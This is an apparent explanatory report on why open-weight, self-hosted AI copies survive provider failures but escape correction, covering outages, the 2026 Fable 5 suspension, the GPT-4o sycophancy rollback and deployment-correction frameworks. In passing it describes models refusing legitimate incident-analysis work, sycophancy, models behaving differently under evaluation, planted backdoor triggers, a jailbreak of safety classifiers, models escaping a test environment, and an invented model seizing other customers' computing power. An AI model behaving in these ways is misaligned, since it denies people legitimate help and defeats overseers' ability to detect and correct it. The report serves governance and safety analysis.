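# Resilience and correctability of AI models that run as independent copies

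## Why a copy that survives its provider also escapes correction

For an organisation that depends on AI, resilience is the ability to keep a service running safely when part of the system fails. Correctability is the ability to change, restrict or shut down running copies of a model after someone finds a flaw in it. An organisation that runs a model on its own machines protects itself against trouble at its supplier, but for the same technical reason, the supplier cannot correct that copy.

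### What possession of the weights allows

A trained AI model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model gives useful outputs. Fairly ordinary software loads the weights and computes answers with them. OpenAI released the language model gpt-oss-120b for download in August 2025. It has about 117 billion weights. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), they take up 60.8 gibibytes, and the model fits on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. A memory stick can hold the file, and a medium-sized organisation can afford a machine that runs the model.

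Most people use AI as a hosted model, which runs on its provider's servers. Users send it requests over a network and never hold the weights. A self-hosted copy runs on machines that its operator controls. The operator is whoever runs the copy, as distinct from the developer who trained and released the model. A model is open-weight if anyone may download its weights. Developers can also give weights to selected customers under contract, so a self-hosted copy need not come from an open release, though most of the evidence concerns open-weight models.

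Anyone who has the file can run it without permission, copy it exactly, and change it. They usually change it by training it further on new examples, which produces a derivative and costs far less than training a model from scratch. NTIA's *Public Safety*, an assessment by a US government agency, cites work that stripped the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for under $200.

### How a local copy outlives trouble at the provider

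Outages are the most familiar problem with hosted AI services. On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) collected the companies' explanations. A routing error kept some users out of ChatGPT for about half an hour, and more errors followed. Anthropic blamed an infrastructure issue, and some Grok services were down for about three and a half hours. No public information has confirmed a common cause. That day, Walker's *Widespread AI outage underway* (2026) noted that single outages are common but that it is unusual for all three services to go down together. Simultaneous outages matter to anyone who uses one hosted service as the backup for another.

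Insolvency works more slowly. Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbot app Character.ai, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in October 2026, as reported in KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* Chapter 11 generally lets a company keep operating while it restructures its debts, so the filing was not itself a shutdown. But it did show that the service depended on outside vendors. *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors* (Rijo, 2026) described a $2.5 million cap covering cloud and safety vendors whose loss could wipe out the data.

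Liquidation is harsher. Internet Policy Review's *Who governs AI infrastructure when its financing fails?* describes the case of UKCloud, which provided cloud services to British public bodies. A court ordered the company into liquidation in October 2022, and the government put in £20 million of working capital, which helped keep services running while customers moved elsewhere. The article also notes that customers who export their data from a proprietary AI service may still lose what the model did with the data.

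A provider can also close a single customer's account, and Anthropic does so routinely. It banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 and received 398,000 appeals, of which about one in ten (42,000) succeeded, according to 新智元's *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's own figures. Many of those bans presumably hit fraud and abuse, so the total is weak evidence of how often accounts are closed wrongly.

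Sanctions and export controls cut customers off by country or nationality, and an order can also affect many customers it doesn't target. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced on 12 June that the company was disabling two models for every customer because of a directive about foreign nationals. Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, reported the models' return on 1 July.

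A local copy keeps running through all of this because none of its computation depends on the provider. An outage or the provider's insolvency can shut down the provider's servers without affecting the copy, and a closed account doesn't matter because the copy requires no login. Sanctions or a government order may make it unlawful for the operator to keep using the model, but the file still works and the operator decides whether to comply. The copy still needs electricity, working hardware and someone to maintain it. If it relies on a hosted search engine or database, that part of the service can fail too.

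### What a developer can still do after a download

Every request to a hosted model passes through machines that the provider controls, so a developer that hosts its own model can intervene in several ways after release. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, catalogue these interventions and call them "largely unenforceable" for open-source models. The table shows what happens to five common measures once a model has been downloaded.

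| Measure | On a hosted model | On a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | The developer blocks accounts or admits only approved customers | Lost: the copy runs for anyone the operator lets in |
| Limit use | The developer caps requests per hour or bars certain applications | Lost as a technical limit; licence terms remain, and someone has to enforce them |
| Filter outputs | Separate software screens requests and answers | Survives only while the operator chooses to run the filter |
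| Replace the version | The developer swaps the weights on its own servers and every user gets the new ones | The developer can publish new weights; the operator decides whether to install them |
| Shut the model down | The developer stops serving it | The developer can stop offering the file; copies already taken keep running |

A copy includes whatever the developer built into the weights before release, such as training to refuse certain requests, but the operator can alter even that. Anything the developer does afterwards affects the copy only if the operator allows it.

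*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases, one hosted and one downloadable. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it hosts, and outside evaluation then found excessive sycophancy (flattering and agreeing with the user) and encouragement of self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which users were downloading more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. OpenAI had warned in the model card that attackers could retrain the released models and that it would then be unable to add protections or revoke access. Download counts are a poor guide to how many copies are running, and nobody has that number, so a developer that issues a correction cannot tell how far it has spread.

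The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, states the general rule: "Sharing model weights is irreversible". Hosting platforms can take a model down, which the report grants is a significant barrier to casual malicious users, but motivated people can still find a copy that someone has stored or posted elsewhere. The rule applies to all the copies taken together, since any operator can quickly delete its own copy but no one party can delete every copy after an open release.

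### Four acts of correction

When the developer of a hosted model switches everyone to an older version, it stops supplying the faulty version, replaces it and stops it from running in a single step, with little need to tell anyone. That may be why people use "withdraw", "patch" and "recall" interchangeably. With self-hosted copies, these are separate steps, and any of them can succeed while the others fail.

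- Withdrawing supply means ceasing to offer the model. It slows the making of new copies and does nothing to copies already in use.
- Notifying operators means telling the people who run copies that a flaw exists. The developer has to know who they are, or hope that they read the announcement. Operators of a derivative that circulates under another name may not realise that the notice concerns them.
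- Replacing copies means getting a repaired or earlier version into service. Somebody has to produce the repair, and each operator then has to test and install it. Bengio and colleagues observe that developers of open-weight models cannot guarantee that users will adopt an update.
- Stopping copies means ending their operation, whether or not a replacement exists. It can be the fastest act because it needs no repair, and it costs the operator the service.

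Strictly speaking, recalling a model means replacing or stopping copies already in use. A developer that deletes a model from Hugging Face has withdrawn it but has not recalled it.

### Three kinds of flaw found late

Tests before release miss some flaws. O'Brien and colleagues mention interactions with other systems that occur only outside the test setting, and harms that take time to develop. The kind of flaw affects how quickly a correction must arrive and who has a reason to apply it.

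An ordinary behavioural fault is a repeatable failure at the job, such as flattering the user, inventing a reference or dropping a line from a summary. The harm grows with use, so the urgency of a fix depends on the task. A two-week delay may be acceptable for marketing copy but not for medication lists. The operator often notices the fault or hears about it from customers, and has a clear interest in fixing it. That interest is weaker when users like the fault, as some may like flattery.

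A copy can have a security weakness that shows no symptoms. One example is a hidden trigger, a phrase or pattern in the input that sets off behaviour somebody planted during training. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, cite research in which as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant one. Open-weight models are more exposed to this than most because they are often modified several times by different people, any of whom could add a trigger. Fixing a weakness becomes much more urgent on the day it is made public, because attackers read the same notice as operators. Operators have a strong motive to act if their own systems are at risk, but a weaker one if an attacker would use the copy against somebody else. If the weakness is that safeguards are too easy to remove, some operators will want to keep it. Casper and colleagues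 report that people have retrained thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

The hardest case is a misaligned disposition, a lasting tendency of a model to pursue aims or behave in ways that neither its developer nor its operator intended. Such a tendency may not show up in tests. O'Brien and colleagues raised the possibility in 2023 that a deceptive model would "play along" under evaluation, and in 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that models had more commonly begun to distinguish test settings from real use. An operator might therefore receive a warning from a distant laboratory about a copy that has never shown a problem. Unmodified copies all have the same tendency, so they could fail in the same way at about the same time. How urgent that is depends on what the copies can do and what they have access to. A copy that administers servers is more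 urgent to correct than one that drafts letters, partly because it could interfere with its own replacement. Much of the harm may also fall on outsiders, which leaves the operator with little reason of its own to act quickly, even when the risk to others is greatest.

Operators can create such a disposition by accident. The 2025 update describes models that gave malicious advice on unrelated topics after researchers trained them further to write insecure code. A derivative can therefore have a flaw that the original lacks and that the original's developer never had a chance to test for.

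### A hospital network in two events

Staff at an imaginary regional hospital network use a hosted model to draft discharge letters, sort referrals and summarise long patient records. As a fallback, the network keeps 40 servers, each running one copy of an open-weight model about the size of gpt-oss-120b, which its technicians have trained further on the network's own letter formats. Both the dependence and the fallback are plausible. Internet Policy Review notes that roughly half of the trusts that run National Health Service hospitals in England already have access to AI that helps radiologists read chest X-rays. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-120b nearly matches its hosted model o3 on HealthBench, a test built from realistic health conversations, though it adds that the model is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. The imaginary network uses its models only for paperwork, and a clinician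 signs off every document.

One Monday the hosted service goes down for two weeks, slightly less time than the suspension of June 2026 lasted. The network sends its requests to the 40 servers instead. Answers come more slowly at busy hours and some summaries wait until evening, but the letters still go out. The servers keep working whether the provider has had a data centre failure, run out of money or received a government order.

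Some months later, researchers find that the local model sometimes leaves drug allergies out of its summaries of very long records. The developer takes the file off Hugging Face, but the network's 40 copies keep running. The developer also publishes a warning, but the network never registered as a user, so its technicians learn of the fault only if one of them happens to see the warning. When the developer releases repaired weights, the technicians have to download them, redo the local training, test the result and install it 40 times. They could also switch the servers off within the hour. While the hosted service is running, the network would lose only its fallback by doing so. If the warning had come on day five of the two-week loss of the hosted service, the network would have had to choose between a model that omits allergies and no model at all. If the hosted model had shown the same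 fault, its developer could have restored an earlier version for every customer that afternoon, and the hospitals would not have had to do anything.

### Four views on what to do

People who agree on these mechanics still disagree about the remedy. Some accept copies that no one can recall, because anyone who could recall a hospital's model could also cut the hospital off. Others would keep the most capable models on servers from which their developers can withdraw them, and allow self-hosting only for weaker ones. A third group wants update channels that deliver notices, fixes and replacement weights to the operators of self-hosted copies. A fourth would call a fallback resilient only if someone can stop or replace it within a stated time while the service continues by other means. Leases, which are permissions to run that lapse unless renewed, might help with this.

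## The case for copies that nobody can withdraw

People who accept copies that nobody can withdraw start from the premise that whoever can stop a faulty model can also stop one that works. A hospital keeps a self-hosted copy in case a supplier or a government cuts off the main service. If that supplier or government can also withdraw the copy, the hospital has no backup. Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral, a French company that releases open-weight models, told an audience in London in 2025 that you need to be able to turn a model on or off, and "you don't want to leave it to another country". The Next Web's *Mistral spent two years warning the US could switch off its rivals* quoted the remark in June 2026, days after the United States had provided an example of this risk.

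Supporters accept that some flaws are discovered only after release. They argue that operators and third parties can repair copies themselves, and that developers can test more thoroughly before a release they cannot reverse.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released the two models, which share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5, for the general public, came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that appear to seek or give help with a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

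Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence to export or transfer either model, or to let any foreign person use it. The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, as well as foreigners inside the United States, because American export law can treat giving them controlled technology as an export. Applying export law to the remote use of a model was new. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had treated remote access to cloud software as outside its export rules. A customer with employees in Canada sued to have the directive struck down.

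The order concerned foreign nationals, but Anthropic switched both models off for every customer within hours. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that this was the only way to comply, because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

Anthropic's other models kept running. New sessions went to the user's default model or to the less powerful Claude Opus 4.8, according to the newsletter Claude Marketplaces, while programs that called Fable 5 by name received errors. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described automated work that stopped mid-task and companies rushing to switch to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones. In Britain, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reported, the member of parliament Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost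 Fable 5.

Lutnick's stated reason was an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* quotes that reason from the letter, which Anthropic says gave no specifics. Officials told the company they had learned of a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

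Anthropic disputed that this justified a shutdown. It said the bypass was narrow and gave access only to routine defensive work. In its own tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. More than 80 security executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this account, but the government's letter contained no technical evidence against it. A senior Commerce official later told Congress that no other agency had reviewed the decision and that the law required no such review, as S&P Global (2026) reported.

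On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted US organisations use Mythos 5 again. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide from 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown, but Anthropic's international security partners were still waiting for Mythos 5. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It also flags more harmless coding requests than before, and Opus 4.8 answers the blocked ones. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, who saw Lutnick's letter, reported for Reuters that the department reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement.

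### An emergency stop that was also an outage

The episode went very well for correctability. Anthropic stopped the model in a single evening, though hundreds of millions of people were using it, then changed the system around it and put it back without customers having to install anything. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, it could have done none of this, and anyone running their own copy could have chosen not to use the new classifier.

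The same facts also support the case for copies that nobody can withdraw. Customers lost a working tool for nearly three weeks over a flaw that its developer considered minor. They had no say beforehand, and the customer that challenged the decision had to go to court. They also couldn't easily tell whether it was a safety measure or a political one. The administration had been in open conflict with Anthropic since February, when the company refused the Pentagon's contract terms. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that some observers saw the order as further punishment. Others thought Anthropic had invited it by describing its own model as too dangerous to release widely.

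The case only partly supports either side. A self-hosted fallback would not have restored access to Fable 5, because Anthropic does not release the model's weights. Customers could still use Opus 4.8, so most of them had to accept lower quality and rush to reconnect their software, which is much less serious than losing AI altogether. Anthropic corrected a filter without changing the underlying model, so its success is little evidence of how quickly a developer could remove a misaligned disposition from the weights, even on its own servers. The case does show that a developer can stop a hosted model before working out how to repair it.

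### Sovereignty for countries and for organisations

Abroad, the suspension prompted arguments about dependence on foreign technology. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that others can unplug infrastructure they control. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) grouped the shutdown with similar cases. Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 after a US executive order, and Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, lost access to American digital services under US sanctions. The council also warned that hosting an American service on French soil would not remove the risk. A local server offers no protection if its software stops working when the American supplier withdraws it.

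Governments have begun to write this into policy. The German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty* describes a proposed EU law on cloud services and AI that aims, in part, to prevent any supplier from holding a "kill switch" over sensitive public workloads. The proposal is narrower than the speeches suggest, as Nolan noted that only about 10% of cloud contracts would carry a strong sovereignty standard. Businesses are moving even more slowly, and some are moving in the other direction. The French defence company Thales, for example, signed a partnership with Google Cloud in May, according to Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*.

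The argument also applies to organisations, even when no foreign government is involved. Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues (2026), in *Project Greenhouse*, a research report from the University of Waterloo in Canada, point out that anyone who relies on an outside provider must accept its changes to price, terms and permitted uses, and may lose access altogether. Some withdrawals are routine. Anthropic retired two older Claude models on 15 June, three days after the suspension began. A hospital that had spent months checking one of them on its own records would have had to start again with another model.

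The national argument does not require copies that nobody can withdraw, because a government that doesn't want another country to be able to shut down its AI can keep that power for itself. It could host a model on public servers, or license copies to its hospitals and retain the means to recall them, and Washington would have no say in either. Sovereignty in this sense only moves the power to correct a model from one country to another. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo that draws on a workshop held five days after the shutdown, expects countries to combine guaranteed access to foreign models with domestic capacity in case that access fails. The memo adds that many national plans lack clear funding and technical expertise.

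Only the organisational argument supports copies that nobody else can withdraw, because an organisation can distrust its own government as much as a foreign one. The argument makes sense for a newspaper or an opposition party, but less sense for a public hospital, which already follows its health ministry's orders about which drugs to stop using.

The Stanford memo also notes that foreign reactions to the suspension were mostly about the kill switch, and that debates on sovereignty have hardly touched on dangers such as rogue AI agents. Many people who make the argument have therefore been thinking mostly about concerns other than correctability, rather than weighing it and deciding against it. Independence also does not guarantee quality or safety. Mensch conceded in June that Mistral did not yet have the best language models, and The Next Web cited an Estonian study in which Mistral's top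 model ranked around 47th of 60 at filtering out Russian disinformation.

### The open letter of July 2026

The American technology industry made its own case on 24 July in an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which emphasises customers' control. The letter had 25 corporate signatories on the first day, including Nvidia and Meta. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX signed over the weekend, according to Constantin's *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (2026), and the list later grew to more than 200 organisations. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later replied to the letter.

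In June, when it was itself being switched off, Anthropic objected to the way the government had acted but accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent legal process. Constantin's remark that Anthropic had already made the letter's argument is therefore only partly right. The signatories go further, because a government that blocks an open-weight model after release can no longer reach the copies.

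Most of the letter concerns competition, cost and American leadership. It argues briefly that organisations that hold the weights can run a model wherever they need it and keep what they have built when a provider changes course. The signatories write that concentrating advanced AI in a few closed models creates "a small number of single points of failure". They concede that developers cannot control weights once they are released, and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. They reply that openness lets many teams find and fix vulnerabilities, as happened with open-source software.

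The number of signatories is weak evidence that the letter's claims are true. Many signatories sell chips, cloud hosting or software to people who run open-weight models, so they would gain from wider use whatever its effect on safety. The letter gives no example of an outside team that found a serious flaw in a released model and repaired it. Its point about single points of failure also needs qualifying, because a thousand companies that run the same open-weight model without a common provider still share every flaw in the weights.

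The comparison with open-source software is helpful up to a point. A programmer who finds a bug in source code can usually read the faulty lines, change them and see why the change works, but nobody can read a model's weights that way. Although outsiders can retrain an open-weight model and test it more thoroughly than a hosted one, they can't tell from a fault in its behaviour which weights to change.

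### Repair by the people who run the copies

Operators can repair their own copies of a model, which in one respect makes downloaded models more correctable than hosted ones. If the developer of a hosted model goes bankrupt or loses interest, customers can't fix it, but anyone with the skill can still try to fix a downloaded copy. The person repairing it may also disagree with the developer about what counts as a fault.

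In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) recounts the investigation. Hugging Face's staff first asked Claude Opus and Fable for help, but the models refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analysing an attack like carrying one out. The staff then turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which helped them reconstruct the intrusion. They used a version that Nvidia had compressed to run faster.

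So Nvidia adapted someone else's model and passed it on, and users got around a restriction they could not have lifted on a hosted service. But Nvidia was compressing a working model, which is a different task from repairing a faulty one.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) divides the people who might misuse an open-weight model into four tiers by skill and resources. The same tiers can sort people who want to fix a model, which helps estimate how many operators could do a repair. The table applies the tiers to the imaginary hospital network, whose local model sometimes drops drug allergies from long summaries.

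| Tier | What they can do with a model | What they could do about the missing allergies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Run existing software without changing the weights | Switch the copy off, or install somebody else's repair |
| Skilled developers | Retrain or edit the model on one machine with public tools | Train it on corrected summaries, or add a program that checks each summary against the patient's allergy list |
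| Professional teams | Retrain the whole model and re-engineer the system around it | Search for related omissions, test the repair widely and publish it |
| Well-resourced actors | Draw on expertise, data and computing power comparable to a developer's | Redo whole stages of training, if they can obtain or replace the original data |

The hospital's technicians belong in the second row, since they have already trained the model on local letter formats. They could probably deal with the allergy omissions, because the fault is specific and they can test for it. The extra program would catch many omissions without changing the weights. A small clinic that only downloaded the model belongs in the first row and has to wait for help.

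Tse and colleagues worry that one capable team can strip a model's safeguards and republish it for users who could never have removed them themselves. In principle, a repaired version can spread quickly by the same route. But while people who want a model without safeguards search for one, an operator whose copy seems to work has no reason to search for a repair.

Retraining can also do damage. Tse and colleagues cite research in which ordinary, harmless training data weakened a model's safety behaviour, so technicians who fix the allergy summaries might weaken a safeguard they never thought to test. Operators also have limited means of checking a repair. Lin and colleagues note that passing tests on some behaviours does not prove that every hidden trigger or unwanted tendency is gone. Developers of open-weight models often withhold the training data and the recipe, so nobody else can remove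 the offending material and train the model again.

Lin's group wants models whose data, code and training steps are all public, which would make that deeper kind of repair possible. They have built one from scratch with a handful of graphics processors. It is a reranker, a model that sorts search results by relevance. That is still far from a general-purpose model, and the group says that competing with large developers across the board would be unrealistic.

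Operators can repair known faults with visible symptoms, and skilled operators can do so without the developer. They are much less able to correct a misaligned disposition. An operator would have to believe the problem exists even though its own copy has never shown it, remove it without access to the original training, and then confirm that it was gone. A well-resourced team might manage this, but it would still depend on thousands of other operators to install the fix.

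### Harder tests before an irreversible release

If nobody can withdraw a model after release, its developer should hold it to a higher standard beforehand. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues published a framework for what that might mean in practice. It is a joint project of Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, which develops the GLM models. Z.AI has a commercial stake in open release, but also first-hand experience of the difficulties.

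The framework covers four factors: where people will deploy the model, who might cause harm with it, what it enables them to do, and how well society can absorb the damage. Once the weights are published, more people can use the model in more places, and the developer can't control who or where. A capability should therefore count as dangerous at a lower level in an open-weight model than in a hosted one. Tse and colleagues don't quantify the difference, and leave the threshold to an overall judgement.

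The framework is more specific about what developers should test. Testers can judge a hosted model as its provider runs it, with filters and monitoring in place. For an open-weight model, they should assume the filters are gone and ask what a well-funded team could get the model to do by retraining it. They should have full access to the model's internals and try to break its safeguards by several methods. The developer then classifies the release as green, yellow or red. Green models are released in full, yellow models get a restricted or gradual release, and red models stay unpublished. If a model turns out to be red after its release, the only remaining option in the framework is "ecosystem-level responses".

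Staged release is the most promising part of this. Z.AI used it for GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Selected security partners first examined the model in controlled settings, and then more people used it through Z.AI's servers. Z.AI published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. While a model is hosted, its developer can correct it in the ordinary way, and real users produce far more varied evidence than a laboratory does.

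Suppose, for example, that a model makes a dangerous omission in one of every 100,000 summaries. A developer that checks 10,000 summaries before release has about a 10% chance of seeing the fault. If users then request a million summaries a day during a month of hosted access, the fault will occur about 300 times. Somebody still has to notice and report it, but it is much more likely to be found than it was before release.

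A longer hosted stage can't catch everything. Tests of the original model can't reveal harms that arise from later retraining or from tools that don't exist yet. A hidden trigger may need an exact phrase that no honest user types. Models that can tell tests from real use remain a problem. Tse and colleagues add that models exploit loopholes in evaluations and that tests of safeguards can make the safeguards look sturdier than they are. Small risks from successive releases can also add up, even if each release looks acceptable on its own.

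Fable 5 shows the limits of testing. Before its launch, Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours in total attacking its safeguards. Within three days of the release, the government had learned of a bypass. If Anthropic is right, the bypass was trivial and testing had achieved its main aim of keeping out serious ones. Still, another team found something that the earlier testers had missed or let pass, and Anthropic could respond only because it still controlled the model.

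The framework leaves out loss of control, the danger that AI systems end up operating outside anyone's control, on the grounds that there is "no substantial evidence that open-weight release exacerbates these" risks compared with closed release. This is the framework's most reassuring statement, but Tse and colleagues cite no study for it, and they promise to add the subject if evidence appears. The statement is best read as a reason for limiting the document's scope. Few people have had the chance to measure such an effect, so we would expect a lack of evidence whether or not the effect exists.

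Supporters of releasing weights do have a point. The models that broke into Hugging Face were OpenAI's own, and nobody had to download them first, so keeping a model on its developer's servers evidently doesn't stop it from escaping control. But the risk depends on how quickly somebody can stop a model after it escapes, as well as on how often models escape. If a disposition stays hidden through laboratory tests and while the developer hosts the model, then appears a year after the weights are public, the developer can only announce what it has found and offer a replacement, and each operator decides whether to believe the warning.

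## The case for keeping capable models where they can be withdrawn

Others conclude from the same late discovery that the developer should not have given up control of the model. They expect some dangers to surface only after release, however long the tests run, so they want the developers of the most capable models to keep the means to restrict or stop them. In practice, this means developers would host these models instead of offering them for download. They don't object to downloads of weaker models, which leaves open how capable a model must be before it should stay hosted, and who should decide.

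David Krueger, a professor at the Mila research institute in Montreal, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the remark alongside Anthropic's admission the same month that, after extensive testing, the company could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

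A model can also become more dangerous without any change to its weights. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company that raises the number of requests customers may send per hour. Agent programs (software that lets a model plan and act over many steps) had stalled a few minutes into each hour under the old limit, but they work under the new one. Startups sell them widely, and somebody uses them to destabilise a small country's government. Tests of the model alone could easily miss this danger, because it comes from combining the new limit with other people's software. In the scenario, the company restores the old limit, which it can do because it runs the servers.

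### A toolkit for developers that still hold the model

In *Deployment corrections*, written for situations like this one, O'Brien and colleagues sort a developer's options into five classes. Four are limits on who may use the model, how often, with which capabilities and for what purposes, and the fifth is shutdown. Besides blocking accounts, capping use and applying filters, a developer can reduce how much text the model can take into account, stop customers from retraining it, or cut off its access to tools such as a web browser. Shutdown ranges from taking the model off the market to cutting the power and destroying the files.

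A developer that can only shut a model down completely has good reason to hesitate, so milder options make early action more likely. In the story about hourly limits, the company exempts emergency services and energy firms it had approved in advance.

The framework has four stages, adapted from computer security. During preparation, the developer decides which evidence will trigger which response and who may order it. For example, if somebody used the model to design a new pathogen, the plan might keep safety-critical customers connected and move everyone else to the previous model. During monitoring, the developer tests the model while it is in service, collects reports and separates real incidents from false alarms. During execution, the developer first contains the incident, for example by closing an account, and then addresses the cause, which may require retraining. During recovery,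 the developer tests the repair, preferably with outsiders, before restoring service, and works out why earlier checks missed the problem.

Another of their invented cases involves something close to a misaligned disposition. A model working on an antiviral drug hijacks other customers' requests to get more computing power. Once more than 3% of answers draw complaints, an automatic rule cuts off all but essential users. The plan allows the security team to act while the chief executive is asleep and the cause is unknown, so the team shuts the model down. The team later establishes that the model itself was responsible, and the company refuses to bring back any earlier version until it knows whether that version would do the same. A rollback only helps if the older model lacks the fault, and successive versions of a model usually share much of their training.

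Shutting down a model can also hurt the people who rely on it. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want developers and safety-critical customers to agree beforehand on a fallback, which could be an older model, ordinary software or human staff. They say contracts should require these plans, permit corrections, and relax uptime guarantees in exceptional cases so that developers don't feel pressure to restart a dangerous model. They add that in some fields it may be safer to limit the AI's role from the start.

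The imaginary hospital network's 40 local servers are a fallback of this kind, so the network combines hosting with some self-hosting. But even a weaker local model may need correcting, as the missing drug allergies showed.

O'Brien and colleagues exclude open-source models from the framework because everything in it depends on continued control over access. They explain what a developer can do with that control but don't weigh it against the benefits of open release.

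*Deployment corrections* dealt mainly with how companies should organise themselves. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) later listed engineering questions that remained, such as how to shut down a model with little disruption to services built on it. Nvidia's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), mentions rollback, discontinuing a model and regular emergency drills. Discontinuing one of the open-weight models that Nvidia distributes would end only the supply of new copies. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) turns the advice on fallbacks into a design rule: a deployment must never create dependencies that prevent a safe rollback or emergency shutdown.

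There is little evidence on how well corrections work. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) analysed 9,705 entries from three databases of AI incidents. They added a category for corrective and restrictive actions because an existing list of safety measures lacked one. But they worked from press reports, and did not check whether companies had carried out the corrections or whether the corrections had reduced the harm.

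### The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

OpenAI's reversal of its GPT-4o update is unusually well documented. The company improves the model partly by rating its answers and training it to give more like the highly rated ones. For this update, it added ratings from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early assessment that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, together weakened the main training signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

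Before OpenAI launched the update, automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company launched the update based on the favourable results.

OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, it had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults. On Tuesday, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*, chief executive Sam Altman announced that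 all free users had the older version and that paying users would follow. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

Casper and colleagues credit outside evaluation with finding the problem, while OpenAI mentions its users and its own monitoring. Either way, a few days of mass use exposed a problem that the tests had missed. It was also unusually easy to correct, because it was only days old and OpenAI had a better version ready. If a misaligned disposition had been present in every version for a year, OpenAI would have had no safe version to restore.

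OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b a little over three months later. If that model had had the same fault, the company could only have offered operators a replacement, and some might have kept the old version if their users liked it. Casper and colleagues don't report a comparable fault in gpt-oss-120b, so their comparison concerns what OpenAI could have done and doesn't show that the open release caused harm. Before the release, OpenAI retrained the model for harmful purposes to see how dangerous it could become. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

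### Reluctant developers, stolen weights and misuse

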